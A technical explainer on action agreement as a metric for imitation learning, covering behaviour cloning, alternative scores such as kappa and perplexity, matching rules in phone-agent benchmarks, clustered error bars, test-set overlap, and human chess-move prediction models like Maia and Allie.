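# Action agreement: measuring how closely a learned policy matches an expert, state by state

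## Policies, experts and the question of whether they match

Action agreement measures how closely one decision-maker follows another. It is used mainly in imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of someone doing it. A tester shows the program situations that the original decision-maker faced and counts how often the program picks the same action. Chess researchers call this move-matching accuracy, and people who build programs that operate phones and computers call it step accuracy. The count makes most sense when the choices form a finite list, such as legal moves, key presses or buttons on a screen. For continuous controls such as steering, researchers usually measure the distance between the two actions instead, because two steering angles are almost never exactly equal.

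Suppose a car is following traffic along a road and decides ten times a second whether to brake. The *state* is the situation the car is in when it decides, described for example by its speed, the gap to the vehicle in front and the colour of the next traffic light. The car has two *discrete actions*, brake and do not brake. A *policy* is a rule that maps states to actions. A deterministic policy, such as "brake whenever the gap is under 20 metres", always chooses the same action in the same state. A random policy gives each action a probability, so at a gap of 22 metres the car might brake with probability 0.7 and not brake with probability 0.3. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, writes this as π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s, where the probabilities of all the actions in a state sum to 1.

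The *expert* is the person or program that supplies the reference choices. In the example it is a human driver, though Santana also allows for a scripted controller or an already trained policy. A *demonstration* is a recording of the expert at work, stored as a sequence of state-action pairs. Ten minutes of driving at ten decisions a second yields 6,000 pairs. *Held-out states* are the states in the recording that the trainer reserves for testing.

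In a *rollout*, the learned policy drives the car. If it brakes late, the next gap is shorter, possibly shorter than any in the driver's recordings, and the policy must then act from that state. On held-out states, the policy's choices don't affect what happens next, because the next state in the recording is the one the human driver produced. The *return* is the total reward over a rollout, for instance one point for every second of safe progress and minus a thousand for a collision. If the only reward is for finishing the task, the average return is the success rate.

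### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to get a policy from demonstrations, and action agreement is more or less built into it. *Behavioural Cloning*, a web page from UNSW, the Australian university that developed the method for aircraft simulators, describes a log of a person's actions "along with the situation that gave rise to the action". Recording that log is the first step, followed by fitting a policy to it and testing the result.

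Fitting treats the log as an ordinary labelled dataset, with states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. The trainer picks a type of model, which according to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) must be expressive enough to capture the expert's behaviour without being so complex that it overfits, and then adjusts the model to make the expert's actions likely. For discrete actions, the usual penalty on each state-action pair is −ln π(a | s), where a is the action the expert took in state s. If the driver braked, the penalty is 0 for a policy that gave braking a probability of 1, 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, and 2.30 for a probability of 0.1. Training reduces the average penalty over all the recorded pairs. As Santana notes, the derivation treats the pairs as independent, which ignores the links between consecutive actions in a single run.

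A large model can memorise its training data, so its score on that data is weak evidence of how well it predicts the expert in new states. Since the model was trained only to predict what the expert did in each state, the obvious test is to have it make the same prediction in states it has not seen. Agreement on held-out states marks each prediction right if it matches the expert's action and wrong if it doesn't.

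Early researchers did not always test this way. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes a 1992 experiment in which three people each flew a simulated aircraft 30 times through a fixed plan of take-off, turns and landing. The researchers logged about 90,000 control events and converted the continuous control settings into discrete actions by dividing them into labelled ranges. They paired each action with the state some moments earlier, since a pilot needs at least a second to respond to anything sudden. They then used this data to build decision trees, which are nested if-then rules, for each control in each stage of the flight. They tested the trees by running them as an autopilot and checking whether the plane flew. To find the smallest set of rules that still worked, they pruned branches until the autopilot could no longer control the plane.

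That kind of test is still the norm where a simulator exists. Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* that imitation learning researchers tend not to use held-out test sets, because running the policy in its environment is more practical. They also observe that the most common scores are based on reward.

### Why count matches at all

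Often there is no simulator. *PersonalAlign* (2026) scores programs that operate a phone on the user's behalf, mainly against recorded actions. Many everyday apps cannot run on an emulator, a software copy of a phone, because of privacy and security restrictions. On a real phone, somebody has to inspect each run by hand to see whether the program did what the user wanted. *MobiBench* (2025), a benchmark for the same kind of program, adds that live tests need hand-written checks for every task, and that advertisements, pop-ups and app updates can change an app between runs. Recorded screenshots avoid this last problem because they do not change.

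Measuring agreement also requires no reward function. The reward of minus one thousand for a collision above was arbitrary, and someone would have to justify it. People often turn to imitation because they cannot specify such values. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. When demonstrations are available, the expert's own action serves as the correct answer.

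Comparing a driving policy with a human driver's recorded choices also endangers nobody and avoids the expense of road tests. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes real-world tests as typically expensive and potentially hazardous. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) adds that most researchers do not have access to a fleet of physical cars.

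Finally, every state gives a data point. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) uses a test set of 884,049 positions from online games, each of which yields a match or a mismatch. A rollout, by contrast, may yield a single success or failure after hundreds of decisions. Gao and colleagues describe a robot cell with automatic scoring and resets that runs about 850 attempts at a drawer task in a day, which is fast for physical testing. The raw counts somewhat overstate the advantage, because neighbouring moments in one drive are nearly identical, so 6,000 matches from a single trip are weaker evidence than 6,000 from many trips.

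### Three claims behind one number

Suppose the braking policy matches the driver in 95% of held-out states. People use a figure like that to support three quite different conclusions.

The most modest claim is that, given another state from the same sort of drive, the policy's action is a good guess at what the driver will do. This is close to what the test measures, and sometimes it is all that is needed. Monroe and colleagues set out to predict the moves of human chess players, including their natural mistakes, partly because such predictions are useful in teaching. A rollout would be the wrong test for that purpose, since a program can win many games without playing like a person.

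A bolder conclusion is that the policy performs as well as the expert, for example that it drives a car as safely. *Ratatouille* (2025), on robots that move among pedestrians, expresses the hope that if the policy reliably reproduces expert-like actions, the robot's behaviour will resemble the expert's. But a held-out test contains no rollouts, so this is an inference from the score. Gavenski and colleagues distrust that inference, classing accuracy as a measure of the model that conveys no useful information about performance in the task. Evidence from driving is more encouraging. Codevilla and colleagues found that two models with identical prediction error can drive very differently, but also that a better choice of test data and error measure made offline scores a significantly better guide to driving quality.

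The third conclusion is that the policy brakes for the same reasons as the driver. Research on human play leans towards this kind of conclusion. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes its models of particular chess players as capturing "individual decision-making style", and one of its main measures is how often the models predict those players' moves. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) makes a claim about thought processes in its title, and supports it partly with the probability that a cognitive model assigns to the moves people played.

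Matching an expert's actions, performing as well as the expert and acting for the same reasons are different things. Suppose a driver brakes in 50 of 1,000 held-out states. A policy that never brakes matches the driver in the other 950, which is 95% agreement, but it will hit any stationary vehicle in its path. A policy that starts every braking manoeuvre half a second earlier than the driver produces mismatches at each stop, yet may well be just as safe. A policy could also match the driver by watching a dashboard lamp that lights up when the pedal is down, even though the lamp is a result of braking and not a reason to brake.

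In the flight experiment, Bain and Sammut report a "clean-up effect". The pilots' logs were full of spurious actions, caused by inconsistency and by corrections after lapses of attention. The pruned trees seem to have left these actions out, so the autopilot flew very smoothly. An agreement count would have treated each omitted correction as an error. The autopilot also made decisions differently from the pilots. Its rules mapped situations directly to actions with no representation of a goal, and Bain and Sammut warn that such a clone can fail entirely in a situation outside the range of its training data. Prediction, performance and way of deciding therefore each need their own evidence, and the sections below test them separately.

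### Who counts as the expert

Here, "expert" means the source of the reference choices, however good or bad that source is. This is the usual term, but Gavenski and colleagues prefer "teacher" and would reserve "expert" for a source that someone has shown to be optimal. By their account, showing this requires, among other things, a finite set of states and demonstrations that cover all of them, conditions that hardly any practical task meets. In practice, the expert is a strong program, one person or a whole population, and what a match means depends on which it is.

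A strong program is the most convenient kind of expert because it can give an action for any state at any time, including states that appear in no recording. In the second half of their study, Monroe and colleagues train a network on games that the chess engine Leela Chess Zero played against itself, with the engine's distribution over moves as the target. The purpose of copying such an expert is to play well, so the main result is a gain of over 100 points of Elo, the standard rating of playing strength. For their models of human play, the main result is the share of moves matched.

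When the expert is an individual human, habits matter as well as skill. Bain and Sammut describe a separate autopilot for each of the three pilots, because pilots can fly the same plan in different ways. One may hold altitude by adjusting the throttle, another by making regular small movements of the elevators. A policy that matched the first pilot perfectly would often disagree with the second, even though both stay level. It can also be hard to get enough data from one person. According to Tang and colleagues, an earlier method of modelling a particular chess player needed 5,000 of that player's games, or about 1,000 hours of play, and fewer than 1% of players on the chess site Lichess have played that many. Their own method needs 20 games.

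Pooling the moves of many humans of a given skill gets around the shortage. The human-play models of Monroe and colleagues take in a position and the ratings of the two players, which range from roughly 500 for weak players to 3,000 for the strongest, and predict the move that the player in that game chose. The expert here is a group of players rather than one person. Players with the same rating pick different moves in the same position, so a policy that names one move cannot match them all. The players' blunders are also part of the reference, so if a weak player overlooked a checkmate and the model predicts it, the prediction counts as wrong.

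## How action agreement is defined and computed

Let a test contain N held-out states, s₁ to s_N, and let aᵢ be the action the expert took in state sᵢ. Write â(sᵢ) for the action to which the policy gives the highest probability in that state. Then

agreement = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[â(sᵢ) = aᵢ]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the two actions are the same and 0 if they differ. This is *top-1* agreement, because only the policy's first choice counts. A policy that gives the expert's action a probability of 0.51 out of two gets the same credit as one that gives it 0.99.

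How good an agreement rate is depends on how many actions are available. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), the top choice of Allie, a model trained to play like a person, matched the human's move in 55.7% of positions, against 51.6% for the earlier Maia models. A chess position has roughly 30 legal moves on average (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, 2024), so 55.7% is far better than random guessing, whereas with only two actions it would be slightly better.

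d3rlpy, an open-source library for learning policies from recorded data, implements the same formula as DiscreteActionMatchEvaluator. The library's algorithms estimate Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s, so â is the action with the highest Q rather than the highest probability. If users don't supply separate evaluation episodes, the evaluator uses the training data, and the score partly measures memorization. A companion class, CompareDiscreteActionMatchEvaluator, replaces the recorded actions with those a second algorithm chooses in the same states.

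In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers first infer a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour, then compute the best policy for that reward, and then count how often its actions match the expert's. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define *learned behaviour accuracy* as the percentage of demonstrated state-action pairs on which the true and learned policies match. They list it beside *inverse learning error*, the difference in value between the two policies under the true reward. That error can be zero even when the policies choose different actions, provided both are optimal, but computing it requires knowing the true reward.

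*On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) computes agreement as a fraction of the problem's states rather than of the recorded state-action pairs. A state that the expert visited 500 times counts once under this method but 500 times when counting recorded pairs, so the two percentages can differ for the same two policies.

### Giving credit for the policy's other choices

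Top-1 agreement uses only the policy's most probable action. *Top-k* agreement counts a match if the expert's action is among the policy's k most probable actions. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) reports top-3 alongside top-1 agreement to allow for the variability of players' decisions. Top-k agreement can be misleading when few actions are available. A chess position with three legal moves always counts as a match at k = 3, and with two actions top-2 agreement is always 100%. Top-3 agreement also doesn't distinguish between an expert action the policy ranked first and one it ranked third.

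Another option is to average the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action, (1/N) Σᵢ π(aᵢ | sᵢ). *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026), which describes a chess model that takes written instructions about how to play, calls this *expected accuracy*. It equals the expected agreement if the policy sampled its actions from its own probabilities instead of always taking the most probable one.

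The two measures can rank models differently. On 127,852 positions from rapid games, Siu and Istead found that Allie matched slightly more human moves than their own model, UniMaia-Aux (56.0% versus 54.9%), but had slightly lower expected accuracy (43.5% versus 44.3%).

Expected accuracy favours overconfidence, though. Suppose that in one position players choose one move 60% of the time and another 40%. A policy that reproduces those probabilities exactly has an expected accuracy of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. A policy that puts 0.99 on the popular move and 0.01 on the other scores 0.598, although it describes the players much worse. Top-1 agreement is 60% for both policies.

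*Log-likelihood* corrects this. It is the average of ln π(aᵢ | sᵢ), which is the training penalty from behaviour cloning with the sign reversed. In the same position, the accurate policy averages −0.67 and the overconfident one −1.85. No policy can average higher than one that matches the expert's true probabilities. Researchers often convert log-likelihood into *perplexity*, exp(−average log-likelihood), because it is easier to interpret. A policy that spreads its probability evenly over four moves, always including the one the expert played, has a perplexity of 4. The accurate policy has a perplexity of about 2 and the overconfident one about 6.3.

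*Predicting Human Chess Moves* uses perplexity to test seven models, one for each skill group, on games from all seven groups. It also tracks the surprise of each move (−log of its probability) through the game, which shows changes that a single match percentage would not. It suggests that prediction becomes less certain in the middle game because more moves are viable there.

Log-likelihood has the drawback of being sensitive to rare, severe errors. If the policy gave zero probability to even one recorded action, the average is infinite, however good the other predictions are. Log-likelihood and expected accuracy also require probabilities, which some programs do not supply. Siu and Istead report expected accuracy only for models with a proper distribution over moves. For language models that output only a move, they measured top-1 agreement. When the move was illegal, they substituted a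 random legal one, which will sometimes match the recorded move by chance.

If the expert is a program that can score every action, one can also compare its ranking of the actions with the policy's. Ruoss and colleagues did this for chess, using the engine Stockfish as the expert. They measured the correlation between the two rankings of all legal moves with Kendall's τ, which ranges from −1 for the reverse order to 1 for the same order. Records of human games don't allow this comparison because they show only the move the player chose.

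### When one action dominates

In many tasks, experts take the same action most of the time, which is how the policy that never brakes reached 95% agreement. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), which trained a program to play Minecraft, found that 35% of human actions were null, meaning no key press and no mouse movement.

In an example with 1,000 states, the expert waits in 900 and acts in 100. Policy A always waits. Policy B waits in 850 of the 900 states where the expert waits, and acts in 90 of the other 100.

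| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches where the expert waited (of 900) | 900 | 850 |
| Matches where the expert acted (of 100) | 0 | 90 |
| Agreement | 90% | 94% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 92% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.72 |

The two policies have similar agreement but differ in *per-action recall*, the share of the expert's choices of a given action that the policy matches. Policy A has a recall of 100% for waiting and 0% for acting, while policy B has 94.4% and 90%. *Balanced accuracy* is the unweighted average of these recalls, so the 100 states where the expert acted count as much in total as the 900 where it waited. With two actions, any policy that ignores the state gets 50%.

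*Cohen's kappa* instead subtracts the matches that two decision-makers would produce by chance if each kept its overall habits but paid no attention to what the other did. *MCP-AgentBench* (2025), which uses kappa to compare an automatic grader with human raters, gives the formula as

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_e is the agreement expected by chance, and P_o is the observed agreement. To get P_e, the share of states in which the expert chose an action is multiplied by the share in which the policy chose it, and the products are summed over all actions. Policy A always waits and the expert waits 90% of the time, so P_e = 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9. Its observed agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is 0. Policy B waits in 860 states (850 matches plus 10 states in which the expert acted) and acts in 140, so P_e = 0.86 × 0.9 + 0.14 × 0.1 = 0.788 and κ = (0.94 − 0.788) / (1 − 0.788) ≈ 0.72.

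Both corrections have problems. Balanced accuracy gives little weight to false alarms when the expert rarely acts. Policy B acted 140 times, 50 of them in states where the expert waited, yet those errors lower its balanced accuracy by less than 3 points. Balanced accuracy also becomes noisy when there are many possible actions, because an action that occurs in three test states counts as much as one that occurs in 900, and a single match moves the rarer action's recall by 33 points. Kappa depends on the mix of states. If policy B kept the same two recalls in a test where the expert acted half the time, its agreement would fall to 92% but its kappa would rise to 0.84. This makes it hard to compare kappas from tasks where the expert acts at different rates.

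Sometimes it is most useful to score the actions that matter separately. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* gives separate matching scores for castling, en passant captures, pawn promotion and threefold repetition, since these moves hardly affect the total score. In *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* (2020), crafting a wooden pickaxe accounted for 0.01% of the recorded actions, so a policy that never did it would lose only 0.01 percentage points of agreement. Yet hard-coding the crafting actions for three of the agents raised their game scores by 30%, 37% and 92%. None of the measures so far reflects how serious an error is unless the tester adds weights for it.

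Comparing overall frequencies is an even weaker test. *COGENT* (2026), a system that simulates people using computers, reports the distance between the pooled mix of action types in its predictions and the mix in human recordings. Its distance is 0.04, where 0 means identical frequencies, compared with 0.12 or more for two other agents. This measures how often each type of action occurs, but not when. In the example above, a policy that acted in 100 states, all of them states where the expert waited, would match the expert's frequencies exactly but have a kappa of −0.11.

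### What counts as the same action

Phone actions are harder to compare than chess moves, which are either identical or not. *Android in the Wild* (2023), a dataset of 715,000 recorded phone tasks and other short episodes, stores the type of each action (such as a gesture, typing or going back), the points where the finger touches and leaves the screen, and any typed text. Two people who press the same button almost never touch the same pixel, so the tester needs a rule for how close two touches must be to count as a match.

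The dataset's own matching rule is loose. Two taps match if they are within 14% of each other, with distances measured as fractions of the screen's width and height, or if both land in the same detected element after the scorer enlarges that element's box to 240% of its original size. A 14% radius covers about 6% of the screen. In a list whose rows each take up 7% of the screen's height, a tap two rows away from the correct one would still count. Scrolls match if they run along the same axis, so scrolling up matches scrolling down.

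Other benchmarks check the target itself. *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (2024) accepts a tap only inside the box of the correct element, because that is how Android devices respond to touch. It also treats the system's back command as equal to tapping an on-screen Back button, whereas *Android in the Wild* counts them as different actions. (A state may also allow several correct actions that no such rule covers.) *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) requires a tap inside the annotated box, the same scroll direction and exactly the same text.

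Because any part of an action can be wrong, many testers report two numbers. *Type match* measures how often the policy chooses the right kind of action, and *exact match* requires the details to be right as well. *COGENT* predicts the type of a human's next action 84.1% of the time and the exact action 59.8% of the time. Qu and colleagues report 85.4% and 63.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that reads images and text, on their dataset of Chinese phone apps. Type match is easier partly because some kinds of action are much more common than others. Taps make up 69.3% of that dataset's training actions, so an agent that only tapped would probably get a type match of around 70%. *You Only Look at Screens* (2023) also gives separate accuracies for the type, the tapped region, the scroll direction and the typed text, which helps to locate a weakness.

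The names also vary between benchmarks. *SpiritSight Agent* (2025) lists "step success rate", "step accuracy" and "action matching score" among the measures used for much the same purpose. A percentage reported under any of these names means little without knowing the matching rule.

Scoring scripts can contain further decisions that a reader would not guess from the headline figure. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bel*, a method for choosing among the actions that a computer-use agent proposes, describe one such script in detail. The developers of an agent called GUI-R1 released it, and Fan and colleagues adopted most of its rules:

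- **Position.** A point within 14% of the screen of the recorded point is right. The script does not check the action's name, so the answer counts whether the agent taps there, hovers there or declares the task finished there.
- **Text.** A typed string is right if its F1 score against the recorded one is at least 0.5. F1 combines the share of the agent's words that are in the recorded text with the share of the recorded words that the agent typed. By word count, "wireless mouse" would pass for "wireless headphones".
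- **Skipped steps.** The script leaves out steps whose recorded action has neither a target nor an argument, such as waiting, going back, pressing a key or stopping. These were 888 of the 9,431 steps on which Fan and colleagues ran GUI-R1-3B.
- **Empty categories.** If the agent gets no step of some action category right, the script drops that whole category from the denominator.

The last rule can lower an agent's score when the agent improves. Suppose an agent gets 720 of 900 taps right and none of 100 scrolls. Its true score is 72%, but the rule drops the scrolls because none are right, which raises the score to 80%. If the agent then learned to get one scroll right, the scrolls would count again and its score would fall to 72.1%. Fan and colleagues kept such categories in their main results. On the complete test sets, keeping or dropping them changed step success in only one case.

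Ignoring the name had a larger effect. When Fan and colleagues required it to match, their method's average improvement grew for all three agents tested, for example from 4.7 to 5.9 points for GUI-R1-3B. Their conclusion still holds under this stricter rule. They also found that, on the scored steps, the script could not read 2,345 of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's answers as proper actions but still counted 486 of them as right from the position or text alone.

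Some testers restrict the comparison to avoid penalising an agent for actions it cannot express. Qu and colleagues score only steps where the predicted action exists in both the benchmark's vocabulary and the agent's. Two agents may then be scored on slightly different sets of steps, so Qu and colleagues limit the difference by publishing a result only if at least 95% of steps qualify.

### Error bars belong to episodes

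An agreement of 94% over 1,000 states is an estimate of how often the policy would agree with the expert over all such states. If the states were independent, the standard error would be √(0.94 × 0.06 / 1,000), or 0.75 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval would extend about 1.5 points either way.

States from one episode are not independent. A driver who is tired, a phone task in an unfamiliar app or a chess player with an unusual style affects every state in the recording, so mismatches come in clumps. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the same problem in language-model tests where many questions share one passage of text. If xᵢ is 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, and x̄ is the average, the corrected standard error is

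SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/N²) × Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) )

with the sum over all ordered pairs of different states from the same episode. When matches and mismatches cluster by episode, these products are mostly positive and the error grows. On one reading test with 9,622 questions, Miller's corrected error was three times the naive one. On another it was only 1.1 times as large, so nobody can assume the factor in advance.

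A rough version of the calculation uses the *design effect*, 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the average number of states per episode and ρ is the correlation between results in the same episode. *GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values of language models, attributes the design effect to the statistician Leslie Kish. If the 1,000 states came from 20 episodes of 50 states and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 10.8, so the states provide as much information as about 93 independent ones. The interval widens from 1.5 to almost 5 points either way.

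A *bootstrap* avoids the algebra. The tester draws 20 episodes at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and computes agreement on all their states. The tester repeats this a few thousand times and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, resamples whole clusters, and Fan and colleagues resample whole tasks. *Android in the Wild* ran a language-model agent on only 288 episodes per test and reported, for its first result, 30.9% with an interval from 25.6% to 36.6%. An interval calculated from 288 independent observations, one per episode, would have that width.

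With few episodes, even the corrected standard error tends to be too small. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters (here, episodes). For smaller tests, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) proposes a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success rate, varying around the overall rate the tester wants to estimate.

Which cluster to resample also depends on the claim. Resampling episodes shows how the score might change with new episodes from the same people. To estimate how it would change with new people, the tester has to resample people, and the three pilots in the 1992 flight experiment would be far too few for that.

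To compare two policies on the same states, Miller recommends taking the difference between their scores on each state and computing the standard error from those differences. If the two policies' scores are equally uncertain and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the estimated gap compared with an unpaired calculation. Pairing helps less when the policies fail on different states. For policies A and B above, it reduces the standard error of the 4-point gap only from 1.21 to 1.18 points, assuming the states are independent. The clustering correction also applies to the differences.

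Agreement can be averaged over episodes or pooled over all steps. *Android in the Wild* divides the number of correct actions in each episode by the episode's length, then averages over episodes. If a policy matches both steps of a two-step task and 9 of 18 steps in a longer one, the average over episodes is 75%, but the pooled share of matching steps is 55%. Averaging over episodes tends to give the higher number because long tasks are usually harder.

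### States the policy has already seen

Wider error bars do not help if the policy has memorised the answers, and test sets contain more familiar states than one might expect.

Chess openings are the clearest case of test states that also appear in the training data. Ruoss and colleagues took their test games from a different month than their training games, but 14.7% of the test positions still appeared in the training data, mostly from the first moves. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) found an overlap of 22.5% between the positions in 10,000 human test games and those in almost ten million training games, although only 5 of the 10,000 games were complete duplicates. If a policy matches the expert in 95% of the repeated states and 50% of the new ones, a 15% overlap raises its score from 50% to nearly 57%. The effect is largest when the expert always makes the same choice in a given state, and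 smaller with human players, who vary their moves even in positions they know well.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), which introduced the Maia models, discards the first ten moves of each game (five by each player) to remove most memorised openings. It also discards moves made with under 30 seconds left, when players may move at random. Siu and Istead follow the ten-move rule on two of their benchmarks. Their results suggest how much openings can matter. ChessGPT-base, a language model trained on chess text, matched 80% of moves on a benchmark of openings and 45% on one covering whole games, though part of that gap arose because the prompts described the opening to be played.

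Removing repeated positions makes the test less like real games, which begin with standard openings. Ruoss and colleagues kept the repeats so that the test would have the same mix of positions as the games it came from. Reporting scores both with and without repeats avoids having to choose. *Chess-World-Model*, which tests whether a program can track the exact position from a list of moves, scored previously unseen positions separately and found that accuracy stayed above 99.9%, so repetition did not explain its results.

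Near-duplicates are harder to find. If the trainer shuffles the frames of a drive recorded ten times a second before splitting them, nearly every test frame will be a tenth of a second away from a training frame, usually with the same action. Splitting by whole episodes prevents this, and *Android in the Wild* does so in its standard test. But two episodes can still have instructions that differ by a single word, so the dataset also offers splits that keep all instructions with the same pattern together, and others that reserve entire apps and websites for testing. Its better imitation agent matched 73.1% of actions on the standard split, 68.5% and 70.4% on new instruction patterns, and 59.7% on new apps and websites. Some of the drop to 59.7% must reflect the real difficulty of an unfamiliar app, so the drop is an upper estimate of how much familiarity raised the standard score.

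## How high agreement can go when the expert varies: predicting human chess moves

A chess player who meets the same position on two evenings may play two different moves. A policy that always gives the same answer can match only one of them, so even a policy with perfect knowledge of the player's habits would score below 100%. The best it can do is name the player's most frequent move every time. The probability of that move, averaged over the test states, is the *agreement ceiling*:

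ceiling = Σₛ d(s) × maxₐ p(a | s)

Here d(s) is the share of the test made up of state s, and p(a | s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in that state.

Suppose that in one position a player chooses among three moves, playing them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. A policy that always plays the first move matches the player 60% of the time, which is the highest agreement possible in that position. A perfect replica would choose its moves at random with the player's own probabilities. The replica and the player would pick the same move with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, so the replica scores 14 percentage points lower than a policy that never plays two of the player's three moves. Two people with these habits would also match each other only 46% of the time, so a policy can agree with people more often than they agree with one another.

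Maximising agreement and reproducing behaviour are therefore different aims. If the tester scores only each policy's most probable move, the replica and the policy that always plays the first move both get 60%. But the replica's average log-likelihood is −0.90, the best possible for this player, while the other policy's is minus infinity.

Real games show a similar gap. On a benchmark of blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes, Siu and Istead found that Allie's most probable move matched the human's 56.4% of the time. Its expected accuracy, the agreement it would reach by sampling its moves, was 44.1%.

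### How much ordinary strong play predicts

How often a good chess program picks the human move is a useful baseline for a model trained on human games. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* measured this for two engines, using nine test sets of about 500,000 positions, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. Stockfish matched between 33% and 41% of moves, depending on how far ahead it searched and on the players' ratings. Leela reached 46% at its strongest.

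Chess sites often make an engine easier to beat by limiting its search, but this did not make Stockfish play more like a human. The deepest-searching version predicted even fairly weak players about as well as any other version did, and every version matched 1900-rated players better than 1100-rated ones. The match rates of Leela's versions barely changed with the players' level. One version matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

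The Maia models use the same kind of network as Leela but learned from human games, 12 million for each rating band. Their best scores ranged from 50.8% for the model trained on 1100-rated players to 52.9% for the model trained on 1900-rated players, only about 7 points above the strongest Leela. Unlike Leela, each Maia model did best on players at or slightly above the level it had trained on, and worse on players further away. The 1900 model matched only 46% of the moves of 1100-rated players. A policy that merely plays good chess would not show such a peak, so scoring a policy against several groups of experts helps show whether it imitates one of them in particular.

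The peaks are fairly shallow, though. The 1100 and 1900 models chose the same move in 65% of positions, so much of what they predict is common to players at both levels. Some of this overlap comes from moves that are obvious to almost everyone, such as recapturing a piece. All the models predicted moves more accurately when the best move was far better than the second best.

Nine separate models also gave erratic predictions from one level to the next. They might predict that players at one rating would find the right move, slightly better players would miss it, and still better players would find it again. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network that takes both players' rating categories as inputs. *Playing Dumb* (2026) explains that this makes it possible to hold a position fixed and change only the rating. In a random sample of positions, the probability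 Maia-2 gave the correct move rose steadily with rating in 27% of cases, compared with 1% for the original models. Its average accuracy on rapid games, which are slower than blitz, was 53.3%, about 2 points above the best single Maia model. Its average perplexity was 4.07, compared with a low of 4.67 among the original models.

### From 52% to 57%

The easiest scores to compare come from a test set that *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* introduced along with Allie. It uses about 18,000 blitz games played on Lichess in 2022, from a pool with roughly equal numbers at each rating level. Removing opening moves and moves made under time pressure, by the same rules as in the original Maia tests, leaves 884,049 positions. In May 2026, Monroe and colleagues used it to compare their Maia-3 models with earlier ones:

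| Model | Moves matched | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-3, large | 57.1% | 79 million |
| Maia-3, medium | 56.6% | 23 million |
| Allie with search | 55.9% | 355 million |
| Allie | 55.7% | 355 million |
| Maia-3, small | 55.4% | 5 million |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% | 175 billion |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 23 million |
| Maia, model closest to the player's rating | 51.6% | 92 million |

GPT-3.5, a general language model from OpenAI, received each game as text and continued it. It matched more moves than Maia-2, although it is not known to have been trained specifically for chess. Its training data may have included far more chess games than Allie's, so its score is weak evidence of how easy the task is.

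The published margins of error are ±0.1 points, roughly what 884,049 independent positions would give. Positions from the same game are not independent, so the true margins must be somewhat wider, but not wide enough to explain Maia-3's 1.2-point lead over Allie with search. Comparisons between papers are less reliable. Siu and Istead report 56.4% for Allie and 55.0% for GPT-3.5 on their version of the Allie benchmark, 0.7 and 1.3 points higher than in the table. Differences in set-up can therefore change a score by as much as the gap between the leading models.

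Monroe and colleagues found that Maia-3 improved on earlier models without search by up to 5 points for very strong players, and by much less for weak ones. In 2020, adding even a little search to the original Maia lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 points. But Allie's search, which runs longer in positions where the model predicts a human would think longer, improved its predictions for players rated 2300 and above. Maia-3 then did even better at those ratings without any search, so a model doesn't need explicit search to predict players who presumably look ahead a lot.

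### What the player remembers

Under the rules of chess, the best move depends only on the current position and a few extra facts, such as whether castling is still allowed and whether the position has occurred before. Tang and colleagues therefore gave Maia-2 only the current position. They acknowledged that the game's history might affect human decisions but called the effect "anecdotally small".

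Measurements suggest that models predict human moves better when they also see the recent history of the game. The previous 12 half-moves (single moves by either player) improved the original Maia's accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Monroe and colleagues tested the small version of Maia-3 with different amounts of history. It scored 54.0% with only the current position and 55.4% with the seven previous positions added, but extending the history to 31 previous positions gave no further improvement. History helped most when predicting weaker players' moves. One likely reason it helps is that people follow plans, so their last few moves are clues to the next one. Earlier moves also reveal something about who is playing.

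*Otter* (Tarun Kumar S, 2026) reports a much larger effect. Adding the last 20 moves raised the model's accuracy on rapid games from 47.6% to 52.9%, and adding the time left on the clock raised it to 55.2%. The gain from history is probably inflated. The version without history scored 5.6 points lower than Maia-2, which doesn't use history either, so the extra input may have made up for weaknesses elsewhere in the model. The test also includes opening moves, and history and clock together added 12.6 points on the first ten half-moves. The clock result is easier to accept, since a player with 20 seconds left will often play differently from one with eight minutes.

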